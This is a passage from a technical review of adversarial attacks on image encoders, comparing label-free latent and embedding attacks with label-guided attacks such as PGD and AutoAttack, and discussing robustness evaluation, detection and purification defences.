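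This lack of direction could matter more in a real network, whose codes have many more coordinates. ViT-S describes each patch with 384 numbers, but a linear classifier with two classes depends on only one direction in that space. A random change typically has only about 5% of its length along that direction. The change made by a latent attack isn't random, but nothing in the attack's objective steers it towards the classifier's direction.

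Adversarial fine-tuning may also make the latent attack worse at finding perturbations that raise the classification loss. It penalises changes to the code that raise this loss but puts little pressure on the encoder to suppress other changes. An encoder trained this way could be most sensitive in directions that don't affect the classifier's output, like the encoder in the example.

A third possibility is that PGD-fea failed to move the code very far. Xu and colleagues don't report how far either attack moved it, but measuring this would help to separate the explanations. If PGD moved the code further than PGD-fea, the latent search must have failed. If PGD-fea moved it further and still changed fewer labels, it moved the code in directions that affect the labels less. The features could be called robust only if neither attack moved them much, which is unlikely for many of the images because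 PGD changed 32% of the labels.

### Why surviving a latent attack can't certify a classifier

In principle, a limit on how far perturbations can move an image's code can guarantee that its label won't change. Let $m$ be the distance from the code to the nearest point where the classifier's output changes, and let $S$ be the largest distance that any perturbation within the budget can move the code. If $S < m$, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

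An attack gives only a lower bound on $S$. In the example, a search that stopped early might move the code by only 0.2, which is less than the margin of 0.3. The label would then appear safe, although the true $S$ is 1.2.

To guarantee that the label won't change, an evaluator needs an upper limit on $S$, such as the Lipschitz constants that Barrett and colleagues built into their VAEs. The example encoder stretches perturbations by at most a factor of 3, which guarantees the label for budgets below 0.1. The label actually holds for budgets below 0.3, because the guarantee allows for a threefold stretch in the direction that the classifier uses, where the encoder doesn't stretch at all.

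High accuracy under a latent attack is even weaker evidence of robustness than a small measured movement of the code, because the attack may have moved the code a long way in a direction that doesn't affect classification. Surviving a label-guided attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust either, but that attack at least searches for misclassifications.

Each attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since every misclassification it causes is a real failure. For MIMIR's ViT-S on CIFAR-10, the limit is 78.41% from PGD-fea and 53.18% from AutoAttack. AutoAttack's limit is lower, so the PGD-fea result adds nothing on its own. Counting an image as robust only if it survives both attacks would show whether PGD-fea finds failures that AutoAttack misses.

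### When there is no label or classifier to attack

Label-guided attacks need a finished classifier, which often doesn't exist yet. Someone who has just pre-trained an encoder may want to know whether it is fragile before fine-tuning it. They could train a quick linear classifier, but they would need labelled images and would test the encoder on only one task.

An attacker may also know the encoder but not the downstream tasks it is used for. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples (2023)* presents AdvEncoder, an attack for this setting that makes a single perturbation for many images. The paper reports high success rates on four image datasets and against encoders trained with 14 self-supervised methods, which don't use labels.

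When several tasks share one encoder, a label-guided attack on one task can miss a weakness in another. Suppose a second classifier uses the first code number of the example encoder and has a margin of 1. Attacking the original classifier changes only the second code number, so it doesn't affect the new classifier. The latent attack moves the first code number by 1.2, which flips the new classifier's label if the move is toward its decision boundary.

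Labels also matter less when people use the decoder's output directly, as in compression or denoising. Kos and colleagues found that an attack can fool a classifier on the codes without turning the reconstruction into the target digit, so a reconstruction attack is the more direct test in these cases.

Label-free attacks can also help test an ordinary classifier. If the correct class's score is 200 higher than the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, because $e^{-200}$ is too small to represent. PGD then has no gradient to follow, even if a small perturbation could change the label. A latent attack's loss doesn't depend on the scores, so it still has a gradient. If the latent attack fools the classifier on more images than the label-guided attack does, the label-guided attack isn't working properly.

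A latent attack can also be targeted without labels: the attacker picks another image and perturbs the input so that its code moves towards that image's code. If the two codes match, every classifier built on the encoder gives both images the same label. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes this targeted version but studies the untargeted one. In a balanced dataset with ten classes, an image picked at random belongs to a different class 90% of the time. Trying several such images as targets would be a stronger test of MIMIR's features than only maximising the distance from the original code.

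### Embedding attacks across classification, segmentation and depth

Researchers who study general-purpose image encoders often call the latent code an embedding. These encoders usually have no decoder, so a label-free attack on them is a latent attack.

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) compared embedding attacks with attacks designed for each task. They tested DINO and DINOv2, encoders that learn without labels by matching the outputs of two networks on altered versions of the same image. They froze each encoder and trained a linear layer on top for each task.

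The comparison for classification is unusually fair because both attacks have a budget of 8/255, a random start, and 20 steps of size 2/255. They differ only in whether they increase the $\ell_2$ distance between embeddings or the classification loss. The embedding attack targets the single token the classifier uses, which summarises the image. It targets the patch embeddings instead for segmentation, which labels every pixel, and for depth estimation, which predicts each pixel's distance from the camera.

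The researchers also tested a version of DINO that they had hardened with DeACL, a method of adversarial fine-tuning without labels. With $\phi$ for the original encoder and $\phi_R$ for the new one, DeACL lowers

$$d(\phi_R(x), \phi(x)) + 2\, d(\phi_R(x+\delta), \phi_R(x))$$

where $d$ is a distance based on cosine similarity. One term keeps the useful features of the original encoder, and the other keeps perturbed codes close to clean ones. The results for the original and hardened versions of the same DINO model were:

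| Task and dataset | Encoder | Clean | Embedding attack | Task-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | Original | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Classification, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | Hardened | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Classification, STL10 (accuracy) | Original | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Classification, STL10 (accuracy) | Hardened | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC (overlap with true regions) | Original | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
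| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC (overlap with true regions) | Hardened | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Depth, NYU-Depth v2 (error) | Original | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Depth, NYU-Depth v2 (error) | Hardened | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

Against the original encoder, the embedding attack is almost as damaging as the specialised attacks in classification and segmentation, partly because neither task's score can fall below zero. With a budget of 8/255, either kind of attack eliminates nearly every correct answer, so the scores can't be used to tell which is stronger. Depth error has no upper limit, and the specialised attack raises it clearly more. On the larger of the two DINOv2 encoders, the embedding attack raises it from 0.46 to 1.29, and the specialised attack to 2.74.

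Hardening produces the same pattern as in MIMIR, but more extreme. On CIFAR-10, the hardened encoder's accuracy is 0.73 under the embedding attack and 0.02 under PGD. Testing it only with embedding attacks would have made it look robust, even though almost every image was vulnerable to PGD. This also answers the objection that PGD-fea might have done badly because of a quirk of MIMIR or of masked autoencoders.

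DeACL trains the encoder against an embedding attack, so another embedding attack tests it on something close to what it was trained to resist. The latent attack overstated the robustness of DeACL's encoder and also of MIMIR's final models, which were trained against label-guided attacks. The latent attack therefore seems to be a poor test of encoders trained either way, though two cases can't show how general this is.

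The method's original developers had reported better results against label-guided attacks. Kowalczuk and colleagues think the difference comes from the data. The earlier work trained and tested on CIFAR-10, while they hardened their encoder on ImageNet and tested it on other datasets. STL10 supports this explanation, since its images come from ImageNet and it is the only classification dataset where hardening clearly helped against PGD. They also hardened the encoder with a budget of 4/255 but tested it at 8/255, so part of the collapse under PGD may come from doubling the budget. Tests at 2/255 and 4/255 would show how much the larger budget contributed.

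### A score for comparing attacks on different tasks

Accuracy, overlap and depth error aren't directly comparable, so Pulfer and colleagues define a relative efficiency. It divides the damage from the label-free attack by the damage from the attack designed for the task:

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{\text{score under label-free attack} - \text{clean score}}{\text{score under task-specific attack} - \text{clean score}}$$

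A value of 0 means that the label-free attack did no damage, and 100 means that it did as much as the specialised attack. Applying the formula to the published figures gives:

| Model | Task | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, original | CIFAR-10 classification | 99% |
| DINO, original | Depth | 57% |
| DINO, hardened | CIFAR-10 classification | 20% |
| DINO, hardened | Depth | 23% |
| MIMIR ViT-S | CIFAR-10 classification | 31% |
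| MIMIR ViT-S | Tiny ImageNet classification | 16% |

For MIMIR, these figures use 100-step PGD as the specialised attack. The score should be read alongside the raw results, because it can rise when the specialised attack gets worse. It also gives little information when both attacks reduce accuracy to zero.

Pulfer and colleagues test 18 encoders, including three sizes of MAE, on tasks from classification to answering questions about images. They report that label-free attacks transfer well between tasks, while an attack designed for one task does more damage on that task but less on others. For a fair comparison, they give every attack the same average distortion, a root-mean-square change of about 2.55 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

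Their attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed codes, after subtracting the average code of many images. The subtraction matters because all the codes may share a large common part, which could keep the similarity high even if an attack changed everything that distinguishes two images. For example, the codes (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), the similarity is −1.

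The printed algorithm starts from the clean image, where this objective has a zero gradient, so anyone reproducing the attack should add a random start.

### Attacking attention instead of the embedding

The best label-free target may also depend on the task. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) attacks vision transformers and CLIP, which learns matching embeddings for images and their captions. The attack moves the embedding and also disturbs the attention matrix, which sets how much each image patch draws on every other patch. It pushes attention away from the patches the model relied on in the clean image.

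With a budget of 2/255, they measured how often each attack fooled three ImageNet classifiers:

| Attack | Uses labels | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Embedding | No | 97.9% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Attention | No | 86.4% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Embedding and attention | No | 98.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% |

These classifiers had no special defence. The embedding attack worked nearly as well as PGD on them, as it had on the original DINO encoder. The success rates are too close to 100% to rank the attacks precisely, and a smaller budget would separate them better.

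Silva and colleagues found that embedding attacks suit classification and finding matching images or captions, while attention attacks suit captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. A plausible reason is that the last three tasks depend on where things are in the image, and attention controls how information moves between locations. An encoder meant for several tasks should therefore be tested with more than one label-free attack.

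Their combined loss, as printed, has a sign problem. The attack minimises this loss, which includes the distance between clean and perturbed embeddings with a positive weight, so that term would pull the two embeddings together.

### Blur and occlusion are not adversarial attacks

*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) reports that masked autoencoders learn robust features, but none of its tests involved a search for the most damaging perturbation. The tests used blurred images, images with the patches that a fine-tuned ViT-B attended to most hidden, and standard collections of corrupted and unusual images.

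The blur and occlusion tests used 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 89.8% under the mildest blur and 80.8% under the strongest. It was still 60.8% with 90% of the most attended patches hidden.

The strongest blur changed pixel values by about 25 brightness steps out of 255 (root mean square). In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a PGD attack that changed no pixel value by more than one step reduced the accuracy of an MAE of the same size to 1.9%. The test images differed, but that can hardly explain the contrast. A tiny change chosen to fool the model can do much more damage than a large change made without regard to the model.

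The occlusion test, which Shrivastava and colleagues call an adversarial masking strategy, is closer to an attack because it uses the model's attention to choose which patches to hide. However, hiding the patches with high attention may not do the most damage, and the method doesn't test alternatives. An MAE has also been pre-trained on many images with missing patches.

Pulfer and colleagues call resistance to ordinary degradation "robustness" and resistance to deliberate attacks "security". By these definitions, the 2026 study measures only robustness.

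Its measurements of the code are still useful for designing an adversarial test. Under the strongest blur, the cosine similarity between clean and blurred codes averaged 0.79 overall, but about 0.92 for correctly classified images and only 0.29 for misclassified ones. With an accuracy of 80.8%, those two groups produce almost exactly the overall average. Most codes barely changed direction, while a minority changed almost completely. The distribution of code shifts over images is more informative than the average, which can hide this split.

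### A protocol for reporting the results

An evaluation that can tell stable features from a badly aimed attack needs to measure the code, the output and the task together:

1. Choose one set of test images, one norm and one way of preparing the images, and keep them the same for every attack. If the perturbed images will exist as ordinary files, save and reload them before scoring, as Pulfer and colleagues do. Rounding to whole brightness steps can remove part of a very small perturbation.
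2. Use several budgets, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. Undefended encoders may already score zero at the larger ones, while differences between hardened encoders may not show up at the smaller ones.
3. Run an untargeted latent attack, a latent attack aimed at the codes of other images, and a label-guided attack on every available task. Add a reconstruction attack if the encoder has a matching decoder. Give all of them the same number of steps and random starts, and check each for signs of a failed search.
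4. Measure the code shift for every perturbed image, including the ones from label-guided attacks. Divide it by the typical distance between the clean codes of different images, so that the scale of the codes doesn't affect the result. A value of 1 then means that the code moved as far as it would for a different picture.
5. If there is a decoder, measure the change from the clean reconstruction and report the ordinary reconstruction error beside it.
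6. Measure each task's score for every set of perturbed images. For classification, also report the share of images that survive all the attacks.
7. Report the spread over images as well as the averages, and publish the clean scores, step sizes and numbers of steps.

Measuring every perturbation in every way makes the results much easier to interpret:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The label-guided attack moves the code further than the latent attack | The latent search failed |
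| The latent attack moves the code far, but accuracy hardly falls | The movement is in directions that this classifier ignores, and another task may still be vulnerable |
| The latent attack fools more images than the label-guided attack | The label-guided search failed |
| The code moves a lot, but the reconstruction hardly changes | The decoder ignores most of the movement |
| The code hardly moves under any attack, and accuracy stays high | The features are probably stable at that budget, though only an upper limit on the code's movement could prove it |

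## Whether a perturbation made for one loss raises the other

A label-free attack and a label-guided attack might exploit the same weaknesses or different ones. One way to find out is to make a perturbation with one loss and measure its effect on the other. If the perturbation also raises the other loss, researchers call this transfer. They use the same word when a perturbation made on one network causes errors in another. Most of the studies below change both the loss and the network, so a lack of transfer could come from either change.

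A perturbation made for one loss can raise the other even if their gradients agree in sign only slightly more often than chance. Suppose an attacker takes a small sign-based step using the gradient of one loss, and the second loss is equally sensitive to every pixel value. If the two gradients have the same sign at 55% of the values, the step raises the second loss by 10% of the maximum, which a step made for that loss would reach. Random noise of the same size on a 224 by 224 colour image typically changes the second loss by only about 0.26% of the maximum, because its effects nearly cancel out.

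### From small autoencoders to unseen classifiers

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, tested whether perturbing an image to damage an autoencoder's output also fools a classifier. In their "no-box" setting, the attacker can't inspect the classifier, query it or obtain its training data, and has at most 20 images from two classes, including the image to perturb. The attacker trains a small autoencoder on these images and uses it to compute the perturbation.

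Li and colleagues expected a plain autoencoder to transfer poorly, since it can copy images without learning to tell the classes apart. They tried two harder tasks that don't use labels, rebuilding an upright image from a rotated one and rebuilding an image from four shuffled tiles. They also tried a task that uses labels, in which the autoencoder has to turn every image in a class into one prototype image chosen from that class. To do this well, the encoder has to detect what separates the two classes and ignore most of what varies within each.

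### Why the attack uses two prototypes

The attack doesn't simply raise the reconstruction error. Let $R$ be the autoencoder's output, $a$ the picture it should produce (the positive prototype) and $b$ a picture from the other class (the negative prototype). With one of each, the attack raises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-\lambda\|R-a\|^2}}{e^{-\lambda\|R-a\|^2} + e^{-\lambda\|R-b\|^2}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, which Li and colleagues set to 1. This is a cross-entropy loss with distances to pictures in place of class scores. They chose it because they considered it non-trivial to run existing gradient-based attacks on autoencoders, and this form lets those attacks run as they would on a classifier.

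As with MIMIR, the search itself would also have worked on the plain error. The more useful difference is that the prototypes give the attack a direction. The loss depends on $R$ only through

$$\|R-a\|^2 - \|R-b\|^2 = 2R\cdot(b-a) + \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2$$

so only movement along the line from $a$ to $b$ counts. Suppose $a = (0,0)$, $b = (2,0)$ and the output starts at $a$. Moving it to $(0,1)$ or to $(1,0)$ raises the plain squared error by 1 in both cases. But the move to $(0,1)$ leaves $L$ at 0.018, while the move to $(1,0)$ raises it to 0.693. The plain error also has a zero gradient when the output equals $a$, which is nearly the case here because the autoencoder has trained on the image under attack. The prototype loss generally doesn't have this problem.

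The published comparisons vary the training task and the search but not this loss, so they don't show how much the prototypes improved the attack. The attack on the autoencoders trained without labels also used pictures from the other class as negative prototypes, so it still needed class information.

### What the labels added

Li and colleagues perturbed 5,000 ImageNet images and tested them on eight classifiers in common use in 2020. The classifiers averaged 87.55% accuracy on the clean images. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.08 equal about 26/255 and 20/255, well above the usual 8/255, and the larger one could leave visible patterns.

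| What the attacker trained | Labels in training | Victims' accuracy, budget 0.1 | Victims' accuracy, budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | No | 57.78% | 65.13% |
| Shuffled-tile autoencoder | No | 46.04% | 54.41% |
| Rotation autoencoder | No | 45.35% | 53.43% |
| Classifier on the same 20 images | Yes | 81.29% | 81.64% |
| Prototype autoencoder, 1 decoder | Yes | 33.94% | 45.73% |
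| Prototype autoencoder, 20 decoders | Yes | 31.26% | 43.11% |
| ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet | Yes | 36.26% | 39.24% |

The plain autoencoder's perturbations lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 30 points at the larger budget. Combining labels with reconstruction made the perturbations much more effective, but the small classifier, which used labels alone, produced the least effective ones. A single label gives a network less to learn from than a whole target picture, and the small classifier overfitted the 20 images. On new images from the same two classes, small classifiers averaged 68.49% accuracy (VGG) and 63.65% (ResNet), while the prototype autoencoders averaged 73.12% when used as classifiers.

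The study has no test with random noise of the same size. The small classifier's perturbations partly substitute for one, because they had the same budget and lowered the victims' scores by only about six points. So the large budget alone doesn't explain the rest of the damage.

It is less clear that the reconstruction error causes the transfer. After 200 steps on the prototype loss, the attack spends another 100 steps on the encoder's output, pushing the code further in the direction that the first stage found. Li and colleagues also tried skipping the first stage and pushing the code towards that of an image from the other class. With 20 decoders, this reduced the victims' accuracy to 32.47%, compared with 31.26% for the full method. Most of the transfer therefore comes from a latent attack on an encoder that has learned to separate classes, and the reconstruction attack lowers accuracy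 by only about one more percentage point.

The method also worked on a commercial celebrity-recognition system, in a test with ten face images for each autoencoder. The system's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40% at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and to 33.67% at 0.08.

### Reconstruction error as a sign of a classifier attack

If attacks on a classifier also raise an autoencoder's error, a defender can treat a high error as a warning that someone has tampered with the input. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) with a very small convolutional autoencoder trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the error separated every plotted PGD example with a budget of 0.1 from the clean images, but it hardly separated C&W examples.

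The size of the perturbation could explain both results. The detector has to use the moving reference, so the perturbation itself counts as error. The average clean error was 0.00051 per pixel value. The PGD perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 3.80, or a mean square of 0.0047, so the error would have risen about tenfold even if the reconstruction hadn't changed. The C&W perturbations had an average length of only 0.157, or a mean square of 0.000008, which is far smaller than the clean error. Random noise as large as the PGD perturbations would probably have triggered the detector too, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

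To catch small perturbations, the detector also checks whether the classifier's prediction differs between the image and its reconstruction. Using both signals, it caught all the PGD examples and 79% to 85% of the C&W examples, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detector.

### Detecting and repairing inputs with a masked autoencoder

Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, used an MAE trained on clean ImageNet images. Their method, DRAM, hides patches of the incoming image and measures how badly the MAE predicts them. Attacks on ResNet-50 classifiers raised this error, although the attacks used neither the MAE nor its loss.

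To detect attacks, DRAM compares the errors with those of clean images using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how much the distributions of two sets of values differ. To repair an image, it searches for a second small perturbation that lowers the MAE's error, adds it to the image and passes the result to the classifier. The printed update adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the error, so a correct implementation would need to subtract it instead.

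Tsai and colleagues compared the MAE with two other self-supervised losses. One comes from a network that predicts how far an image has been rotated, and the other is the contrastive loss of SimCLR. Every detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%. The repair figures are accuracies for an ordinary ResNet-50, which scored between 0% and 6.4% on these attacks before repair:

| Attack | Detected: MAE | Detected: rotation | Detected: contrastive | After repair: MAE | After repair: rotation | After repair: contrastive |
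|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 96.8% | 83.7% | 40.8% | 20.5% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 91.3% | 90.3% | 64.8% | 21.3% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 81.6% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ of 1 | 59.0% | 55.1% | 42.9% | 39.6% | 0.6% | 15.6% |
| C&W, $\ell_2$ of 1 | 57.4% | 35.2% | 39.8% | 41.8% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| AutoAttack | 82.0% | 76.5% | 49.5% | 22.4% | 1.5% | 3.3% |

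Across all eight attacks, detection rates averaged 82.5% for the MAE, 74.0% for rotation and 51.8% for the contrastive loss. Against PGD at 8/255, the MAE was only one point better than rotation. So attacks on a classifier also disturb other tasks, and a higher reconstruction error isn't evidence of a special link between classification and reconstruction.

The repair results distinguish the losses better. PGD at 8/255 raised the rotation loss enough for 90% detection, but lowering that loss again restored only 1.5% accuracy, while lowering the MAE's error restored 21.3%. Successful repair is a stronger sign of shared weaknesses than detection is, because following the gradient to lower the MAE's error has to move the input away from the classifier's mistake at least some of the time.

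Repair worked best on the $\ell_2$ attacks, which were the hardest to detect. Their perturbations are tiny, averaging less than one brightness step per pixel value on a 224 by 224 image. They may push an image just past the classifier's decision boundary, where almost any further change could undo the attack. Adding random noise of the same size as the repair would show how much of the recovery depends on the MAE, but the study doesn't include that test.

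On a ResNet-50 that had already undergone adversarial training, DRAM raised average accuracy under attack from 22.5% to 25.5%, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 8.8 points. An attacker who knows the defence can optimise against both losses. Tsai and colleagues plot the resulting accuracy but don't give the numerical values.

### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

A purifier cleans every input before classification, without checking for an attack first. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Adversarial Masked Autoencoder Purifier with Defense Transferability*, trained a masked autoencoder to do this. The encoder receives half the patches of a perturbed image, and the training loss compares the output with the whole clean image. On CIFAR-10, the purifier raised a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 0% to 88.73%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.78% to 92.30%. A purifier trained only on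 CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet, where accuracy under attack was 70.62% at 4/255. Perturbations against different classifiers must therefore have enough in common for one autoencoder to recognise them.

These figures measure how well the purifier removes perturbations made without it, not how robust the whole system is to attack. Chen and Lu define the attack on the classifier alone and describe none that goes through the purifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (76.22%) than on clean images (73.67%). A worst-case attack on the whole system couldn't raise accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the images unchanged.

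In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested their purifiers more severely. Like DRAM, the basic version changes the input to lower an MAE's error. Another version uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also trains on masked images. The main attack backpropagates through both the purifier and the classifier, runs for 200 steps and averages over 20 random draws at each step. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it left the MAE version with 40.53% accuracy and the MaskDiT version with 50.57%. Fine-tuning the purifiers with the classifier's loss raised accuracy to 45.15% and 62.13%, respectively.

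The same MAE version scored 78.89%, nearly twice as much, when the attack used an approximation of the purifier's gradient instead of the true one. The two papers' results for DiffPure, an earlier purifier based on a diffusion model, differ by a similar amount. Chen and Lu measured 87.29% under standard AutoAttack, while Dou and colleagues list 42.20% under the stronger attack, with a larger classifier. Chen and Lu's MAE purifier could lose a similar amount under the stronger attack.

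An attacker can also optimise against the reconstruction and classification losses together. At one setting, however, this left the two MaskDiT versions at 87.24% and 88.27%, so the standard attack gives the more relevant figures.

### Does a classifier attack have to raise the reconstruction error?

Dou and colleagues also measured the MAE's error directly on images attacked with AutoAttack at increasing budgets. The error rose with the budget, as did the change in the decoder's attention. They argue that the perturbation makes the model draw on irrelevant patches when it fills in the hidden ones. When they replaced the MAE with an older convolutional network that also fills in missing regions, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was only 6.75%. This fits their explanation, but the two networks also differ in ways other than attention.

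They offer a proof that the error on an attacked image is at least half the clean error plus a term that grows with the change in attention. One step drops the cross terms from a squared sum, so it fails when the perturbation improves the prediction. In the earlier three-value image, the model predicts 1.5 for a hidden value of 1.8. Raising both visible values by 0.1 moves the prediction to 1.6, and the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.04, but the step requires it to be at least 0.05. So although researchers have observed that classifier attacks raise reconstruction error, the rise is not guaranteed.

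### How far one attack can stand in for the other

None of the five studies reports the effect of random noise with the same norm as the attack:

| Study | Matched budgets | Random noise of equal norm | Attack through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Liu and colleagues | Not between PGD and C&W | No | No |
| Tsai and colleagues | Yes, the same attacks for each loss | No | Yes, but only plotted |
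| Chen and Lu | Yes | No | None described |
| Dou and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

The missing noise control matters more for detection than for the no-box attack, because noise alone raises an error measured against the perturbed input. A simple check would perturb only the visible patches and keep the hidden ones clean. If the error still rose more than under noise of the same size, the perturbation would have damaged the prediction itself.

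The results support the idea that the two losses are sensitive to some of the same perturbations, but the two attacks aren't interchangeable. The plain autoencoder's perturbations left the classifiers 57.78% accurate at a budget of about 26/255. In the DRAM study, PGD aimed directly at an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 0% at 8/255. Part of that gap arises because the autoencoder's perturbations were made without access to the classifiers, so the gap doesn't measure only the difference between the losses.

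A cleaner test would use one encoder with both a decoder and a classification layer, and measure both losses under a reconstruction attack, a label-guided attack and random noise of the same norm. Dividing each rise in a loss by the rise from the attack designed for that loss would show how strongly the attacks transfer in both directions.
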